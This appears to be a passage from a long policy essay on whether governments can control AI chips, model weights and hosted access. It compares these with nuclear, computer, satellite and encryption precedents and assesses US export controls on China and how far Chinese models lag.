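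Models are also harder to reproduce. A competent programmer could write an encryption program from a textbook and run it on a home computer, but rebuilding a frontier model from a research paper takes an enormous amount of compute. Corgea's *The Crypto Wars Are Back This Time Over AI Models* notes that restrictions are easier to enforce on a hosted model than they were on encryption, because a hosted model has a chokepoint. That advantage largely disappears once a developer publishes the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that controls can then work only at the right chokepoints.

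In the 1990s, the US government could delay the spread of strong encryption because the companies that supplied most of the world's software were American. It has similar power over hosted models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but many of the leading open-weight models come from Chinese companies, which don't need an American licence to publish them.

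## Which past technology AI most resembles

AI chips, model weights and hosted access each resemble a different past technology. AI chips are most like the supercomputers of the 1980s, which only a few companies could make. Published weights are much like encryption software. Hosted access is closest to renting a channel on a satellite, because the customer uses an expensive machine that someone else owns and can switch off. Fissile material is as hard to make as AI chips, but far fewer buyers want it, and a small amount matters much more.

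Seven properties go a long way towards deciding whether a government can control a technology. The past cases compare as follows:

| Property | Fissile material | Computers | Communications satellites | Encryption software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Few countries can enrich or reprocess | Few makers of supercomputers, many of ordinary processors | Few manufacturers | None: a competent programmer can write it |
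| Copying | Each kilogram takes more work | Each machine takes a factory | Each one takes a factory | Free |
| Detection | Radiation helps, but small centrifuge plants are easy to hide | Easy for supercomputers, hard for workstations | Easy | Very hard |
| Civilian use | Narrow: power, medicine, research | Very broad | Moderate: television, telephone, data | Very broad once the internet grew |
| Owners | Governments and licensed companies | Companies, universities, governments | Companies and governments | Anyone |
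| Progress | Slow | Very fast | Slow | Slow, though code-breaking sped up |
| Value | At a threshold: enough for one bomb | Mostly by degrees | Mostly by degrees | At a threshold: too strong to break |

The three parts of AI look like this:

| Property | AI chips | Model weights | Hosted access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | A few designers, one main manufacturer, one supplier of the best lithography machines | A few developers at the frontier, more of them some months behind | The same developers, plus anyone who runs an open-weight model |
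| Copying | Each chip takes a place on a production line | Free | Customers can't copy the model but can distil its output |
| Detection | Easy in a large data centre, hard in a shipment | Very hard | Easy for the seller, who handles every request |
| Civilian use | Very broad | Very broad | Very broad |
| Owners | Mostly cloud companies and developers | The developer, or anyone after release | The developer or a cloud company |
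| Progress | Very fast | Very fast | Very fast |
| Value | By degrees | By degrees, perhaps with thresholds | By degrees, perhaps with thresholds |
| Closest past case | Supercomputers | Encryption software | Rented satellite capacity |

AI chips are only partly comparable to supercomputers. The 1984 supercomputer accord at first covered only a few models, and most businesses had no use for a supercomputer. Companies now sell AI chips by the million to customers in nearly every industry. Controls could push some of those customers towards non-American suppliers. A Malaysian data-centre company that fears losing its licence has reason to consider Huawei's chips, much as satellite buyers had reason to avoid American parts.

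All three parts of AI differ from the early nuclear programme in who owns them. Klyman and Piliero (2024) report in *AI and the A-bomb* that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. In 1945 the US government already owned the technology it wanted to keep secret, but today it has to regulate companies that make money by spreading their technology.

### A bomb, a training run and a file

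The IAEA's "significant quantity" for a bomb is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Uranium is so dense that 25 kilograms would fit in a large drinks bottle.

For a frontier training run, take 10²⁶ operations, the line that both the AI Diffusion Rule and China's draft export rules drew. An H200 can perform about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. If it averages 40 per cent of that speed for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, one chip completes

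1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 6.2 × 10²¹ operations,

so the run needs

10²⁶ ÷ (6.2 × 10²¹) ≈ 16,000 chips.

Sixteen thousand chips would fill 2,000 servers of eight chips each and draw about 20 megawatts, not counting cooling. A training run ten times larger would need ten times as many chips or take ten times as long.

The result of the run is a file. A model with 2 trillion parameters, another line in the Chinese draft, takes up 2 terabytes if the developer stores each parameter in one byte. That fits on a portable drive. Over a connection of one gigabit a second, someone could send it abroad in

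(2 × 10¹² × 8) ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds,

or about four and a half hours. Running it takes far less hardware than training it. An H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory, so two servers, with 16 chips between them, could hold the whole model. A thief with the file therefore needs about a thousandth of the chips that the developer used. Serving millions of customers would take many more, but a small group of hackers doesn't have millions of customers.

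A government that diverts half of a significant quantity of plutonium probably cannot build a bomb, but one that obtains half of the 16,000 chips can still finish the same training run in 180 days. Losing a few chips is therefore less alarming than losing a little plutonium, but small losses of chips add up. If inspectors lost track of 1 per cent of a million chips, the missing 10,000 could finish the run in about five months. But chips are solid objects that can carry serial numbers, so counting them is easier than measuring plutonium dissolved in a pipe.

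A working cluster of 2,000 servers is also harder to hide than the cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant that Kemp described. Once the machines are running, then, uranium enrichment is harder to detect than AI computing, although people usually assume the opposite.

### The chip as a centrifuge

In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) make the most detailed argument for controlling AI through its hardware, based on four properties of compute. Large clusters are detectable because they need so much power and equipment. Chips are excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can keep others from using it. Compute is quantifiable because an inspector can count chips and look up their speed. The supply chain is concentrated in a few companies. They rate compute high on all four properties, but a trained model high on concentration, medium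 on excludability, and low on detectability and quantifiability.

An appendix compares AI training to uranium enrichment. Both are slow, expensive steps that turn an ordinary input into something powerful, and both depend on equipment that few can make. Chip production is more concentrated. Each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while some steps in making advanced chips have only one.

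Sastry and colleagues also point out that a chip corresponds to a centrifuge, not to uranium as in the usual comparison. The uranium corresponds to the data being processed, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Suppliers have long sold reactor fuel to many countries under safeguards, but they have been much more reluctant to sell centrifuges. On this reading, the nuclear precedent supports strict limits on AI chips together with generous hosted access, which gives customers the output without the machine. Patel's comparison with enriched uranium understated his case, because a chip goes on working for years, while a kilogram of uranium makes no more uranium.

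A centrifuge in an enrichment plant only enriches uranium, whereas an AI chip can train a model this month and search for new drugs the next. The buyer may also want the chip for work that no hosted model does. Someone refused an AI chip can therefore lose a business, while someone refused a centrifuge loses very little if they can buy fuel.

Sastry and colleagues list many other weaknesses in their own proposal:

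- Better algorithms, cheaper computing and training split among smaller sites all weaken the controls over time, as do smuggling, renting abroad and supply chains without American parts.
- Some specialised models need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations, or about 16 H200s for 90 days by the arithmetic above.

- Chips aren't radioactive, so border officials can't detect them the way they detect uranium.
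- Monitoring who uses compute can expose private and commercial information, and it concentrates power in whoever does the monitoring.

The most serious difference they list is that someone who obtains a model's weights can skip the expensive step of training it. They find no obvious nuclear parallel. Stolen or published bomb designs have rarely been enough to produce a bomb, because whoever has them still lacks the material. *The Trouble With the Nuclear AI Analogy*, an essay in Foreign Affairs, similarly objects that nothing in the nuclear world corresponds to giving the public a powerful capability that anyone can use and improve.

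The history of computers helps show how much the other weaknesses matter. Goodman and colleagues devised a test that used two levels of performance. L was the level a hostile country could get anyway, and U was the level an important military use needed. As L rose towards U, the room for a limit shrank.

Whether the same happens with AI depends on what the government is trying to prevent. If it wants to keep a particular capability away from criminals, such as finding software flaws as well as Mythos does, its controls weaken over time. The compute needed for that capability falls every year as algorithms improve, while the compute that criminals can get rises. If it wants to stop a rival from having the best models in the world, the compute needed rises too, because each generation of frontier models takes more than the last. Sastry and colleagues make the same distinction between absolute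 and relative capability. Chip controls are thus better suited to preserving a lead than to keeping a particular capability from spreading. Nuclear controls could do the latter because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't halve every year or so, as the compute needed for a given AI capability does.

### Generality, excludability and value by degrees

In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reject the comparison on three grounds. Horowitz directs Perry World House, a global-affairs centre at the University of Pennsylvania, and Kahn is an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

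Critics of the comparison with nuclear weapons argue that AI has more general uses. Nuclear power supplies less than a tenth of the world's energy, and the bomb is by far the most important political use of splitting the atom. AI has uses throughout the economy, and most of its military uses, such as helping officers make decisions, are not weapons. The critics add that AI is only one of several things that could help a country build weapons of mass destruction. More physicists with doctorates would also help, but nobody regulates doctorates as weapons.

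The point about breadth is right. The comparison with doctorates was weaker even in June 2025, because a physicist, unlike an AI model, can't be copied. It looks worse after a year in which AI agents broke into companies on their own. The claim that AI is "not a weapon at all" no longer fits everything AI agents do.

Klyman and Piliero make the objection about generality more precise. They argue that nuclear policy can draw a hard line between peaceful and military programmes, but that no such line separates an AI system that helps design medicines from one that helps design neurotoxins. The nuclear line is less natural than they suggest, since a plant that makes reactor fuel has already done most of the enrichment needed for a bomb. But nuclear inspectors can test a sample to see whether uranium is enriched to 4 per cent or 90, and there is no equivalent single measurement for an AI model.

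Horowitz and Kahn also distinguish AI from nuclear weapons by excludability, or how easily others can be kept from acquiring a technology. They say that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. They accept that compute comes closest and that TSMC, ASML and Nvidia dominate its supply. But they think that dominance is temporary, and they note reports of large-scale smuggling to China. They also doubt that hardware will remain decisive if better algorithms can replace it.

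Low-grade uranium ore is common, so describing nuclear technology as dependent on finite raw materials found in a few places exaggerates its contrast with AI. The main obstacle was enrichment, and centrifuges made that easier. Both AI and nuclear technology therefore rely on a difficult industrial process that rivals eventually learn. The real disagreement is over how long that takes. The American monopoly on the bomb lasted four years, but controls on enrichment delayed poorly run states for decades afterwards.

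Their last objection, that AI's value rises gradually with its quality, is the most persuasive. Even a crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, whereas a slightly worse AI model is only slightly less useful, like an older aircraft. If open-weight models a few months behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, criminals and armies, then a rival denied the best chips can still get most of what it wanted from AI.

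Horowitz and Kahn then concede that superintelligence could change this by giving its creator a lasting advantage, though they call the idea ambiguous and unproven. That concession matters because *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks and his co-authors, is built around that possibility, so on this point the two camps disagree about a forecast. A model short of superintelligence may also give its owner a sharp but brief advantage if it finds security flaws nobody else can find. That advantage would last until defenders patch the flaws or rivals catch up.

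The two sides are also closer on policy than their titles suggest, since neither expects controls to block access permanently. Horowitz and Kahn accept that export controls can gain a government some time, and ask how it would use that time. Sastry and colleagues likewise suggest that controls on compute may affect when people get a capability more than whether they get it.

Horowitz and Kahn prefer models such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization, which set standards for things that many people already have, over a nuclear-style agency. Klyman and Piliero look to agreements that limit behaviour, such as the 1972 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union on how their warships should act when close to each other, which didn't require either side to give up ships. Such rules remain useful as technology changes because they don't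 depend on a technical limit. But breaches would be harder to prove with AI, because a government can deny that it sent an AI agent to break into a foreign power station, whereas a collision at sea is obvious to both navies.

### What a precedent can prove

A precedent can show that something is possible. For example, nuclear safeguards show that rival governments will sometimes let foreign inspectors count dangerous material. A precedent can also serve as a warning or suggest a cause to look for. But it can't show that the same policy will work again, because there was only one early nuclear age and nobody knows how it would have gone under other policies. In her review, Hatz reports that Ord makes this caveat about his own research, and Zaidi and Dafoe make it about theirs.

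Hatz identifies three uses of the nuclear comparison that don't require AI to be much like a bomb. It supplies concepts, such as deterrence and stability, that help people describe a rivalry precisely, including how it differs from the Cold War. It offers warnings, such as the failure of the Baruch Plan. It also widens the range of policies people will discuss. Serious officials once proposed that an international body own every uranium mine, which makes an international body for AI chips sound less absurd.

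Her defence is sound for the first two uses, but the third needs more care because the Acheson-Lilienthal Report shows only that officials can propose such a plan. Her selection of works also tends to favour the comparison, because she included only works that already use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. She left out those that discuss the analogy without engaging with a nuclear case or theory.

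She also notes that the best comparison may change faster than scholars can study it. Earlier works in her review drew mostly on the 1940s, when the atomic bomb was being developed, while recent ones draw more on the treaties and inspections of later decades.

### How comparisons steer decisions

In the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is Like…*, legal scholar Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI, including a brain, an alien, a slave, a weapon and a pollutant. Two correspond closely to the dispute over chips: AI as a "critical strategic asset", like nuclear weapons, and AI as a "generally enabling technology", like electricity. The first makes it seem natural to guard AI, and the second to spread it.

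When someone uses an analogy to predict that export controls will work, the prediction can be wrong. Maas argues that a metaphor can't strictly be wrong, only more or less suitable for a purpose. That is fair for a figure of speech, but it doesn't extend to predictions based on one.

There is little experimental evidence that such language changes opinions. Maas describes a 2011 experiment in which researchers told some people that crime was a "beast" and others that it was a "virus". Those who read about a beast were more likely to recommend tougher policing, but a majority of both groups supported it, so the metaphor changed only the size of the majority. *From tools to thieves* (2025) collected over 12,000 metaphors for AI from Americans over a year. Those who described AI as a thief trusted it less, but this is a correlation, and people who already distrust AI have good reason to choose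 that word. Neither study tested whether comparing AI to nuclear weapons makes people more likely to favour export controls.

Evidence of how analogies affect leaders comes mainly from history. In *Analogies at War*, the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied how American officials reasoned about Vietnam in the 1960s. He argues that analogies helped officials judge what was at stake, which options were moral, and how likely each was to succeed, and didn't just justify decisions already made. Officials took Munich, where Britain and France gave in to Hitler in 1938, as a warning against appeasement, and the Korean War as a sign that they could escalate gradually. Dien Bien Phu, where Vietnamese forces defeated the French in 1954, suggested that they would fail, but it had less influence. Khong found that people tend to choose an analogy for superficial similarities and keep it even when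 the evidence contradicts it.

The Strategist's *Another Munich crisis?* treats the weakness as inherent in the method, but accepts that officials in a crisis may have little but history to go on.

The Manhattan Project analogy may invite the same mistake. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting American policy. Besides the congressional commission's call for such a programme, she cites Chris Wright, the energy secretary, who in February 2025 called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Both efforts involve brilliant scientists, huge spending and a foreign rival, but the wartime project differed in having one customer and a clear finish, a bomb that exploded. It also began from fear of a German bomb, and Germany turned out to be nowhere near one. A government that thinks in these terms will look for a finish line and assume that its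 rival is rushing towards it. Rendall and colleagues warn that this belief could provoke China into a race.

Gibbons doesn't reject every nuclear comparison. She sees a parallel between an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company, who can decide to release a model that others might use to harm millions of people. This comparison holds up because it is about one person's power to decide, whether or not a model resembles a warhead. LaRoche and Panda (2026) also draw a domestic lesson in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, arguing that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks.

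AI can be compared to nuclear technology in several ways. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's security-studies centre, compares AI to nuclear winter rather than nuclear war. It warns that treating AI as a sudden blast encourages the all-or-nothing thinking of the arms race.

### Choosing a precedent and testing it

People usually cite the precedent that supports the policy they already favor. Those who want to deny China chips talk about uranium. Huang talks about microprocessors, electricity and the telecommunications companies that lost foreign markets. Supporters of open weights talk about encryption, where the government gave up most of its controls. Nuclear history alone has supplied models for a race (the Manhattan Project), an inspectorate (the IAEA), a bargain with buyers (Atoms for Peace) and a standoff (mutual assured destruction). The 1984 supercomputer accord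 is the closer match for AI chips, but hardly anyone cites it, perhaps because it isn't frightening and few people remember it.

A better way to choose is to look for causes. *Analogical Reasoning (in Strategy)*, an online guide for business strategists, describes a method from Carroll and Sørensen (2024) that separates two kinds of likeness. One is a shared feature, such as being dual-use. The other is a shared cause, something that produced the old outcome and is at work again. Only a shared cause supports a prediction. Adapted to technology controls, the method comes down to four questions:

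1. Which part of AI does the comparison concern?
2. What made the old control succeed or fail?
3. Is the same cause present now?
4. Which difference could reverse the result?

The control of fissile material gives much less support to AI chip controls than the small number of nuclear states suggests. Nuclear weapons stayed rare partly because enrichment was hard, and advanced chips are also hard to make. But they stayed rare mainly because most countries never tried to get them, and many of those countries had an ally's protection. Nearly every government and large company wants AI chips. American alliances still help control chips, but by restraining sellers rather than buyers, as they did under the supercomputer accord. Taiwan, the Netherlands and Japan hold most of the chokepoints in chip production outside the United States.

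The argument that model weights will spread because encryption did is stronger. The encryption program PGP spread because copying it was free and one release was enough, and both are true of published weights. But only a limited number of developers can train a frontier model, and each has to decide whether to publish it, so frontier weights might not spread as PGP did.

Huang's comparison of AI with electricity explains a good deal about the benefits of adoption, which Ding's research supports, but the comparison doesn't settle whether a Chinese lab should get another 16,000 chips.

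## Whether chip controls have slowed China

American export controls have probably left Chinese AI developers with much less compute than they would otherwise have bought, but the best Chinese models have recently trailed the best public American ones by only two to eight months, depending on the model and how the gap is measured. Critics of the controls see this short lag as proof that they failed, while supporters see it as proof that they were too loose. The dispute is hard to settle because the rules kept changing, restricted chips kept reaching China, and nobody knows how far Chinese labs would have got without the controls.

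### From the H800 to the H20

In October 2022, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began requiring licences to send China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them. The rule covered a chip only if it was fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia therefore made versions of its A100 and H100 with slower connections, called the A800 and H800, and legally sold them to Chinese customers for about a year. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train V3, the base of the R1 model that alarmed American investors in January 2025.

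BIS closed this gap in October 2023 by dropping the test of connection speed and relying on processing performance. Nvidia responded with the H20, which scored about 2,400 on that measure, half the new limit of 4,800, but could read its memory faster than an H100. The H20 was therefore slow at training models, but it was good at running them because a chip answering users' questions must repeatedly read the model's weights from memory.

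In April 2025, the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 as well, which stopped sales until Huang persuaded the president to allow them that summer. By then, Chinese regulators were questioning Nvidia about supposed security flaws and discouraging companies from buying the chip, so some of China's shortage was its own government's choice.

### The conditions on the H200

After a summit with Xi in 2025, Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The resulting rule, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), took effect on 15 January. It offers case-by-case review to chips that score below 21,000 and read their memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. The score is total processing performance, the measure on the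 control list. Using the manufacturers' figures for 8-bit operations, four chips compare as follows:

| Chip | Score | Memory speed (GB per second) | Under both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 × 8 ≈ 2,400 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 × 8 ≈ 15,800 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 × 8 ≈ 20,900 | 6,000 | Yes, just |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 × 8 = 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The rule lists the H200 and the MI325X as qualifying chips, and its performance limit is barely above the MI325X's score. The B200, which Nvidia was already selling in the United States, exceeds both of the rule's limits, so applications to send it to China still face a presumption of denial.

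The rule also caps volume. For each product, China and Macau together may receive no more than half the processing performance that American customers have received for use in the United States since the product went on sale. If American customers had received a million H200s, China could get 500,000, enough for about 31 of the 16,000-chip training runs calculated in the previous section. The cap is looser than it sounds because each product has its own allowance, which doesn't shrink when American customers move on to newer chips.

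Under a less noticed condition, the exporter must verify that companies renting out the chips, and their customers, will not pass on model weights trained on the chips to anyone the application didn't name, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, that would prevent a Chinese lab from training a model on rented, licensed H200s and then publishing it for anyone to download. The condition would be hard to enforce because a file of weights doesn't show which chips produced it.

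BIS expected the new policy to bring in only about 100 more licence applications a year. Nvidia didn't ship the first H200s to China until the summer (Stan, *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China*, August 2026).

### Subsidiaries and rented chips

Chinese companies could also use chips abroad, by buying them through foreign subsidiaries or renting them.

In May 2026, BIS reminded exporters that the licence requirement depends on where a company is headquartered, according to Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A Chinese cloud company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needed a licence just as its parent did. This requirement already existed, but exporters had reason to be unsure about it while the unenforced Diffusion Rule remained in the regulations.

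Chinese companies could still rent computing capacity abroad. TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware* describes how companies such as Singapore-based Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing capacity to Chinese technology giants. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, each billion dollars buys about 33,000 chips, enough for two of those training runs.

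BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and finally removed the Diffusion Rule's requirements from the regulations. Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means a combined score above 12,000,000, counting linked data centres as one. In H200s, that is

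12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips.

At that size, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would take more than five years. But Chinese developers have produced strong models with much less. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations. On the previous section's assumptions, one H200 completes 6.2 × 10²¹ operations in 90 days, so 760 of them would need

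4.2 × 10²⁴ ÷ (760 × 6.2 × 10²¹) × 90 ≈ 80 days.

The rule would therefore stop a Chinese lab from renting enough chips in one place for a frontier-sized training run, but the lab could still repeat its own best work from a year earlier. The limit would also slow the many experiments that labs do before a final run, because those need compute too.

The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts, because BIS considers them less of a threat. But the same chips can train a language model when they aren't being used for recommendations, and an inspector would have to monitor what the chips are running to tell the difference. American companies can also avoid the new licence requirement for chips going to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries if the exporter files monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access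 to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

The Commerce Department may enforce the rule half-heartedly. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) normally drafts its own rules, but the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote this one. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department had resisted the rule "to the bitter end".

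### Nvidia stops shipping to China

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping licensed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H200, to China. Reuters reports that she gave no reason and didn't say whether the halt was permanent. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of these products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, enough for five training runs of 10²⁶ operations.

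Huang had lobbied for months for permission to sell the H200, and Nvidia announced the halt five days after he resigned. The board also set up a standing committee on national security and export controls. Its chair, Harvey Jones, said national security was "making major changes in our marketplace", according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Nvidia therefore most likely stopped sales because it was cautious about Washington. But demand may also have been uncertain, since Nvidia was still forecasting no data-centre revenue from China in August, when it disclosed the first shipments.

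### How much compute China has

No one has published a complete count of China's AI chips. A 2025 Epoch AI survey of large AI clusters put about 75 per cent of their computing power in the United States and 15 per cent in China. The survey covered only a fraction of the world's clusters, and Chinese owners had good reason to hide theirs. It also counted chips by location, so a cluster in Malaysia rented to a Chinese company didn't count as Chinese.

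Huawei's Ascend 910C scores about 12,500, roughly four-fifths of an H200's score. Huawei's main difficulty is making enough of them. Many of its earlier chips used processors that TSMC had made for intermediaries. TSMC said it did not know they would go to Huawei. The Center for Strategic and International Studies estimated in March 2025 that Huawei had obtained more than two million of these processors. That route is now closed, so Huawei relies on SMIC, which lacks ASML's best machines and has to print fine circuits in more steps, with more defects. Huawei also needs high-bandwidth memory. Three companies in South Korea and the United States make nearly all of it, and American rules have restricted its sale to China since December 2024.

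Estimates of Huawei's output vary with the speaker's position on the controls. In June 2025 the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, who was defending the controls, told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. In April 2026 Huang, who wanted the controls relaxed, spoke of millions.

In September 2025, Huawei announced a chip for 2026 that would perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, followed by one twice as fast in late 2027 and one four times as fast as the first in late 2028. Their scores would be 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000. On that schedule, Huawei would match the H200, which Nvidia began selling in 2024, at the end of 2027, and would still be short of the B200 a year later. Huawei can partly make up for this by linking more chips together, but that requires making more of them.

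Smuggling adds an uncertain number of chips to China's supply. The Center for a New American Security estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The low estimate is too few for one 16,000-chip training run, while the middle estimate is enough for nearly nine. Court cases establish only a minimum. In December 2025, for example, American prosecutors described a network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or about 5,000 chips at the price assumed above. Future cases will not show whether smuggling is rising, because enforcement is changing too. Miller Chevalier reports that BIS received an extra $44 million for enforcement and related work in fiscal 2026 and has asked for another $215 million, so investigators could catch more smugglers even if smuggling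 declines.

Chinese developers say they are short of chips. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told an interviewer in 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026, Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American labs within three to five years at 20 per cent or less. He said American labs could devote huge amounts of compute to research, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. Complaining about a shortage may help a company win government support, but Lin's remarks are more believable because telling customers that American models will probably stay ahead is bad for business.

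### How far behind Chinese models are

When Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had beaten Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a popular ranking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), published a week later by the British and American governments' AI testing centres, found that K3 trailed the best American models in a simulated attack on a company's network. K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, while the best American models completed 28.5. In another test with 41 software flaws, K3 never gained full control of the program, while the best models did so for 20 flaws on average.

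The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) measures the overall lag by estimating each model's ability and each task's difficulty from which tasks the models pass and fail, then putting all the models on one scale. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro performed about as well as an American model released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, the lag had appeared to be two months. CAISI committed to its tests in advance and included two that weren't public, so developers had less chance to prepare their models for them.

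A lag of eight months can hide a large difference in ability. V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. Every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so GPT-5.5's odds were higher by a factor of

10^(460 ÷ 400) ≈ 14.

On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 14 times in 15.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, uses a public index instead. He takes the day a model's weights came out and looks back to the first day a public closed model had reached the same score. The lag then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. His results are at the lower end of the range:

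| Measured by | Chinese model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Average from 2023 | 7 months (between 4 and 14) |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | About 6 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3, July 2026 | 95 days |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, November 2026 | 64 days at release, 93 days by 3 December |

The lag seems to be shrinking, although the table mixes methods that produce different estimates. The Decoder reports that the British centre, using one method, put the gap between open and closed models at six to ten months in early 2025 and more recently at four to seven. The January 2026 rule can't explain Kimi K3, because Moonshot released the model before Nvidia disclosed any H200 shipments to China.

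All these measurements cover only models that the public can use. If American labs keep their strongest models to themselves, China's measured lag can shrink even as its actual lag grows.

### Failed or too loose?

Measuring the controls' effect would require knowing how China would have progressed if it had been free to buy any chip since 2022. Even comparing its progress before and after the controls is hard, because Epoch AI's data series starts in 2023, when the first rule was already in force.

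Some arithmetic shows what lag to expect from a shortage of chips alone. Suppose training runs grow fourfold each year and better algorithms make each operation three times as productive, so that the effective compute behind the best models grows twelvefold. If Chinese labs know the same algorithms but have only a fraction r of the American compute, their lag in months is

12 × log(1/r) ÷ log(12).

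| Chinese compute as a share of American | Expected lag |
|---|---|
| Half | 3 months |
| A fifth | 8 months |
| A tenth | 11 months |
| A twentieth | 14 months |

The growth rates are rough, and a country's total compute isn't the same as the compute in its largest training run. But when AI improves this fast, even a tenfold shortage of chips sets a country back by less than a year, so a lag of some months doesn't show that the controls failed. A policy that halved China's compute would add only about three months to its lag, which is less than the difference between CAISI's estimates and Raschka's.

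The lags measured in 2026 are also shorter than would be expected from a tenfold shortage. Chinese labs may have more compute than estimated, thanks to old H800s, smuggling and rented clusters. If so, the controls were too loose, and tightening them would work. Alternatively, compute may matter less than American officials think. Epoch AI's figures give some support to this second explanation, since they place Kimi K2 Thinking only slightly below Grok 4. The American company xAI had released Grok 4 four months earlier and trained it with roughly 120 times as much compute, although Epoch AI calls its compute figure for Grok speculative.

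Distillation could also explain the short lag. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model. Distillation saves a lab a lot of compute, but the lab can't start until its rival releases a model. A lab that relied on it would tend to stay close behind its rival, and its models might do worse on tests they hadn't seen, which is roughly what CAISI found with DeepSeek. If distillation does explain the lag, restricting access to American models might slow China more than restricting chips.

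The two main readings make different predictions:

| Evidence | If chips no longer hold China back | If leaks have kept China close |
|---|---|---|
| The lag after the cut-offs of November 2026 | Changes little | Widens |
| The price of renting an Nvidia chip in China | Close to the price elsewhere | Much higher |
| The chips that train the best Chinese models | Increasingly Chinese | Still mostly Nvidia's, often abroad |
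| Chinese companies free to choose | Often buy Huawei | Buy Nvidia when they can |

Chen Jing, the Chinese technology researcher, told Global Times that existing H20s and H200s could sustain Chinese companies' current operations for six to twelve months. A wider lag might not appear until mid-2027 or later, and its cause would be unclear if American labs had meanwhile become better at preventing distillation. The rental market should provide evidence sooner. Data centres that already provide Chinese companies with more compute than the November rule allows have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence to continue. Their applications could give Washington its first good count of the chips China rents abroad, though the government may not publish it.

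Many Chinese commentators take a third view, that the controls hurt China now but speed up the development of Chinese chips. Global Times cites a trial in June 2026 in which Huawei and a unit of China Mobile used Ascend chips to run AI models on a working telephone network, on long-input tasks that suit Nvidia's H200. The German broadcaster DW reports that the chip shortage has also pushed Chinese companies towards open models that are "good enough".

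Chen told a state newspaper that training on Chinese hardware remains difficult. That admission carries more weight than the newspaper's predictions of success, because a state newspaper has reason to call American controls self-defeating. Beijing had also been spending heavily on chipmaking since 2014, long before the first AI chip rule, and would probably have continued without it. The controls did give Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. If that demand helps Chinese chipmaking more than the loss of foreign equipment and memory hurts it, Huawei should beat the schedule it announced in 2025 and make the chips in large numbers.

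## Whether access to AI models can be restricted

A government can have a hosted model switched off within hours, but blocking only some users is much harder. The United States learned this in June 2026, when it applied export controls to a hosted model. Once a developer has published a model's weights, nobody can switch it off.

### The order of 12 June

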